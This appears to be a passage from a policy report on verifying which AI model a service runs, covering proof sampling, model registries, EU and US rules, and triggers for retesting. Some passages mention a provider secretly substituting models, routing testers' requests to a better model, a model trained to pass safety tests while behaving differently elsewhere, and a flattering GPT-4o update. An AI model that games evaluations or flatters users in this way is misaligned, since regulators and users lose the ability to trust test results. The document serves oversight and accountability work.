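Since proofs can come after the answers, a provider could prove only a random sample of its answers. This would work much better than sending test questions, because the provider can't give audited requests special treatment if an outsider picks them after it has answered.

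If the provider sends a share s of its requests to a substitute, the chance that k random proofs all miss the substitution is

(1 − s)ᵏ.

Suppose the provider sends a fifth of requests to the substitute, the share at which the MMD test did no better than chance. If the provider has to prove which model answered 14 of the requests, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them went to the substitute, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. Checking all 14 proofs would take about four minutes.

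Now suppose a service answers a million requests a day, each as long as those in FlashProve's test:

| | 1,000 random requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for proving | One, for 2.6 hours | About 108, all day |
| Proofs to store | 19 GB | 19 TB |
| Smallest substituted share with a 95% chance of discovery | 0.3% | Any |
| Days until the commitment needs new preparation | About 16,000 | 16 |

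The sample is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know whether an audit still applies to a service in general. Proving everything takes a thousand times as much work and only improves a result that was already good.

For the sample to be fair, however, the provider must not choose it, and must fix its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove, which signed receipts would ensure. An answer without a proof has to count as a failure, because a dishonest provider would otherwise report a technical fault whenever the sample included a substituted answer. The list of requests also has to be complete, which customers can test by looking for their own receipts in it.

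Sampling does little to protect an individual customer, because checking one request in a thousand will almost certainly miss a single answer changed by an attacker. Providers could also keep their records for a few weeks and prove which model produced any given answer on request, perhaps for a small fee. The pharmacist could then ask for a proof covering the advice about the two drugs, and Example AI wouldn't have to produce proofs for everyone else's answers.

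## Registries and legal duties to identify a model

In the pharmacist's case, the software needs a trustworthy place to look up the commitment to Model M's weights, which a government registry could provide. A model registry is a central database where developers must record their AI models, much as drug companies record their products with a regulator. The registries governments have proposed or built so far hold much less identifying information than a commitment would provide, and most of their entries cover more than one version of a model.

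### Two proposals for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country keep a confidential register of the most powerful models. Developers would have to describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights. Registration would start slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then a new model. Deploying or using an unregistered model above that level would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask developers for evidence of registration.

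The proposal doesn't define where one model ends and the next begins. For example, Hadfield and colleagues write that nobody could legally use the next iteration of GPT-4 until OpenAI had registered it. But OpenAI later released three dated snapshots of GPT-4o alone, and many more versions in ChatGPT. OpenAI would have had to register all of them if each counted as an iteration, but if only a new generation counted, one entry would have covered them all, including the April 2025 version that flattered users.

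*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, proposes that AI developers register models by family. It notes that GPT-3 was already a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and had since grown to at least fifty. The proposal is modelled on a US Food and Drug Administration rule that lets a company register drugs together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. An AI developer would register a model family, with full details, before giving the public access to it, and then add later versions to the family by name.

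A model would qualify if it met any of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) in training
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters active at a time
- at least 10²³ operations, and either training mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a demonstrated ability to help people in one

McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. The basic part of an entry would list the developer's legal name and contact details, the family's trade name, a unique name for each version, its release date and whether it is still on the market.

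A new version would need a complete new submission only if it exceeded the most capable version in the family by 20% in size, training compute, amount of data or score on a test of some dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Developers would also check every entry twice a year and start a new family for a model released more than two years after the first registration.

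These rules are designed to find more powerful models and would miss some changes that matter to a safety tester. For example, a developer might retrain a model so that it refuses far fewer harmful requests. Because the model is no larger and the extra training is small, the developer would only have to add a name. The test results in the family's entry would still describe an older version.

The 20% rule also needs a fixed starting point. If developers compare each version with the one before, they can make a model 19% larger four times in a row and double its size (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without a new submission. Comparing each version with the last complete submission would prevent this.

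McKernon and colleagues also describe an American database of medical devices that would be a better precedent for evaluators. It records each device's unique identifier, name, model and version so that regulators can follow the device throughout its life. An AI registry could similarly issue a number for each snapshot and store the commitment to its weights, the release date, and hashes of the system prompt and classifiers. An institute could then include the number in its report.

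### Existing registers in New York, China and the EU

The first significant register that McKernon and colleagues found began in New York City in 2019. Each entry describes an algorithmic tool that a city agency uses, including its purpose and the date it came into use.

China announced a national register in 2021 and expanded it over the next two years. Developers of algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion must report their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. For generative AI services open to the public, the internet regulator also publishes lists of completed filings, and since 2024 it has told apps to display the model's name and filing number. Each entry covers a company's named service, so a user can check that the company has filed it but can't tell from the number which version of the weights the service is running.

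The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must enter their contact details and the system's trade name, purpose and status. McKernon and colleagues call the database mainly a contact directory. Each entry describes a product for a particular use, and the required information does not include the version of the language model inside the product. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems in the database.

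None of these registers has an entry for a snapshot. McKernon and colleagues' list of version names would come closest, but the developer would choose the names and could still change what each name refers to.

### What the EU asks model developers to document

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which developers can follow by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which the developer fills in and keeps up to date. The developer has to give some of the answers to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own products, without being asked. The EU's AI Office sees its part of the form only if it asks, and national authorities have to ask through the AI Office. These fields are the most useful for identifying a model:

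| Field | What the developer enters | Authorities, on request | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, and the names of all public versions that the form covers | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of the model's origin, such as a hash or a URL endpoint, "where available" | Yes | No |
| Model dependencies | Any general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one | Yes | Yes |
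| How data was obtained | Among other things, any models that generated training data | Yes | No |

The form's example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B". Meta offers that model in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and only the second has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can list both names in the same field, but the rest of the form then has one set of answers for two models that behave very differently. The developer could also list an alias, because the field is for names of public versions, and these names don't have to stay fixed to one version.

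The authenticity field is the only one that could connect the form to particular weights. It does this well for a downloadable model if the developer enters a hash. For a hosted model, the developer can instead enter a web address, which shows whose service it is but not which weights are running there. Many developers also use a single address for all their models, with the model specified in each request. DeepSeek could have entered the same address for all ten releases of deepseek-chat.

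The evidence also doesn't reach the people who could use it most. PharmaDesk's maker would learn the model's name and its parent models, but not the hash, even if Example AI had supplied one. A hash wouldn't prove which model was answering, but the maker could have listed it in its bill of materials for an auditor to check later.

The form is better on ancestry. Cursor would have had to tell companies building on Composer 2 that it came from Kimi K2.5. But a developer that distils a model, training it on another model's answers, records the teacher under the methods for obtaining data, a part of the form that downstream providers can't see. So a company using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B would learn about Llama from the form but might not learn about R1 from it, although the model's name includes R1.

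The form has no field for the system prompt or safety classifiers used in the developer's own service, so it would not record a change to either.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

A company that modifies someone else's model needs to know whether it has to fill in a form of its own. The Commission answered this in guidelines published in July 2025. If C(original) is the computing power that went into training the original model, and C(change) is what the modifier used, the modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model when

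C(change) > C(original) / 3.

The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk.

Composer 2 is well above the threshold. If the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as the base model required, or nine times the threshold. But Fraser and colleagues found that refusals can weaken after far less training than the threshold, and quantizing a model or merging it with another takes almost no training compute. The rule reasonably spares small businesses from documenting every adapter they train, but it is a poor guide to whether an old safety result still applies. Abraham and Bucknall add that it mainly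 concerns fine-tuning and leaves out most changes to the rest of the served system.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and again when it releases a "substantially modified version". The law doesn't define this phrase or set a numerical threshold for it. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them report it. The transparency report must include the release date and intended uses, among other things, but doesn't have to include a snapshot name or a hash.

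Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification. This is a slight overstatement, because the law requires developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, not to their models. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and these also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

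### Bills before the US Congress

Three federal bills, none of them law in early December 2026, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would therefore need a rule for deciding whether an evaluated model is still the same model after an update.

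The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed definition available of a substantial modification to a model. The text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

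This definition usefully covers more than changes to the weights. A company that connected an old model to new tools would probably have to report it. But the definition is circular, because a developer has to know whether a change calls for a risk assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. It also mentions only deployment, so a new round of post-training under an old name might not count. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to set clearer criteria.

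The bill would also have government-licensed private auditors examine the largest developers. They would mainly assess the company, including its safety framework, governance, monitoring and handling of risks, rather than a specific snapshot of a model. Yet an auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. If a model caused harm after an update, the auditor and the regulator would have to establish whether the auditor had verified the harmful version, and under the July text neither would necessarily have a hash with which to compare the versions.

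Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing depends on model identity even more than reporting does. If an approval covered only a model's name, the developer could replace the weights and keep the approval, but if it covered the exact weights, even fixing a small fault would require a new one. A workable law would have to allow some changes in advance and record the rest.

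Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. This is the most promising of the three designs for identifying models, because an evaluator with that access could hash the weights on the day of the test. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text, so they could add a requirement to do this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, refers to "frontier models" without defining them. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

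### Three triggers for disclosure and new tests

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace terms such as "substantial modification" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark scores change by more than a set amount, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
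- A drift trigger applies when the model's behavioural fingerprint changes by more than a set amount over a large collection of prompts. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tokenizer, set of tools or limit on computing power per answer. The provider then has to record the change publicly within a fixed time.

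They describe their thresholds as illustrations. The triggers would probably have worked like this on some of the changes discussed so far:

| Change | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Probably not | Probably | No |
| New post-training of V4-Flash | If refusals or abilities changed enough | Probably | No |
| Removal of a safety classifier | If the tests go through the whole service | Perhaps not | Yes |
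| Switch to an 8-bit copy | Probably not | Probably not | No |

All three would miss a switch to an 8-bit copy. Abraham and Bucknall count quantization as a change to the model, not to the system around it, so their list of components omits it. The MMD test hardly ever detects such a copy, so a drift trigger based on a similar test would miss it too. Abraham and Bucknall could fix this by adding the weights to their list. Any change in the hash of the weights would then require an entry in the public log, even if no one could measure its effect.

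Under the capability trigger, a provider can't know whether an update has crossed the threshold until it has tested the update. In practice it would need to run a short screening test after each change, and a full evaluation only when the short test found a difference. The short test would also find a difference by chance fairly often. Suppose the provider sends 500 harmful requests before and after an update, and a fall of two percentage points in the refusal rate counts as a trigger. If the true refusal rate stays at 96%, the measured rate will still fall by at least that much about 6% of the time. With 5,000 requests, this would almost never happen.

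For someone trying to identify a tested system, the component trigger is the most useful of the three. The provider knows when it has changed a classifier and can log the date automatically, without anyone having to agree on a benchmark or measure behaviour. Eight of the nine companies in the Scorecard already publish a changelog, but only two mark the changes that affect safety. Even a late entry would help. An entry made at a 30-day deadline, for example, would have come too late to warn users about GPT-4o's four-day episode, but researchers could have used it to work out which of their conversations the episode affected.

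The drift trigger is more useful as a check on the provider's log. If outsiders find that a service's answers have changed and the log has no entry to explain it, a regulator has a reason to ask what happened. This works only if outsiders are allowed to run the tests.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour for testers

Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be used to restrict it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid certain competing uses, such as using the model to build a rival product. A university that publishes a refusal rate isn't building a rival product, so the count of six reflects possible obstacles more than actual bans. The terms pose a greater risk to researchers who also develop models or whose results a competitor might use.

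As an example of enforcement, Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. They note that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. But Anthropic told *WIRED* at the time that it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the case is weak evidence that companies use these clauses to prevent safety tests. It does show that a company can cut off a customer it believes has broken such a clause, and few academic groups could do much about that.

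Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark a service in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set time. Similar protections exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

If the rule required testers to notify the provider in advance, a dishonest provider could send their requests to a better model, which is the hardest attack to defend against in black-box testing. Requiring notice after the test instead would avoid this. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude testing firms such as Artificial Analysis, whose comparison of hosts revealed differences that customers would otherwise have missed. Requiring testers to disclose who pays them would be better. The rule would also have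 to stop providers from closing testers' accounts, since a provider could otherwise end a study that depends on its API without going to court.

### Burden, secrecy and gaming

Companies can reasonably object that these duties cost money and slow improvements. McKernon and colleagues share some of this concern. They reject the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, because these would put constant pressure on developers without revealing much more than twice-yearly reports. They also warn that detailed duties could burden start-ups.

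Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report changes and sometimes repeat their tests. The comparison is fair up to a point, but AI systems can change several times a week, far more often than drugs do. The burden depends mostly on what developers must do after each change. Repeating a two-hundred-page evaluation after every new system prompt would be unreasonable, while adding a dated line to a log takes almost no work. The burden is therefore a much stronger argument against broad capability triggers than against a log of components.

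One reason to limit who can see a registry entry is that details of training could help competitors or less careful developers, as McKernon and colleagues point out. Hadfield and colleagues would show entries only to governments. But a fully confidential registry would be little use to the pharmacist or to a researcher repeating a published test. The EU's form varies the level of detail by recipient. For example, the AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, while everyone else entitled to the information gets only a range. A registry could do the same by making the snapshot's name, dates and commitment public and restricting access to the training details.

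Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer could also train a model to do well on the official safety tests while its behaviour outside those tests changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and giving approved outsiders secret tests, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

Compute thresholds can also become outdated. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to get more capable models from the same computing power as their methods improve, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to include. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a small model as dangerous as today's largest would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

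### Open-weight models

These duties are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers for hosted services, where one company controls what users get, and left open-weight models to later work. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't log what thousands of other people do to them or withdraw a faulty version that others have copied. Requiring everyone who fine-tunes a model to register the result would fill a registry with harmless variants, and people who remove a model's refusals on purpose would be the least likely to comply.

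Open-weight models are easier to identify than hosted ones. If a registry held the hashes of the original files, users could compare them with the hashes of their own copy. A mismatch would mean that the original's safety results might not apply to that copy. The original developer would have to register only once per release.

The law could then put further duties on hosts, which are far fewer than the people who modify models. A host that sells access to gpt-oss-120b could have to state the hash and precision of the files it runs, or name the registered model from which it made its own copy. Replicate and Together AI each do part of this already, so other hosts could probably do it at modest cost. These duties would not cover someone who runs a modified model on a private computer, and a host could lie about its files undetected unless someone could check them through an inspection or a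 proof.
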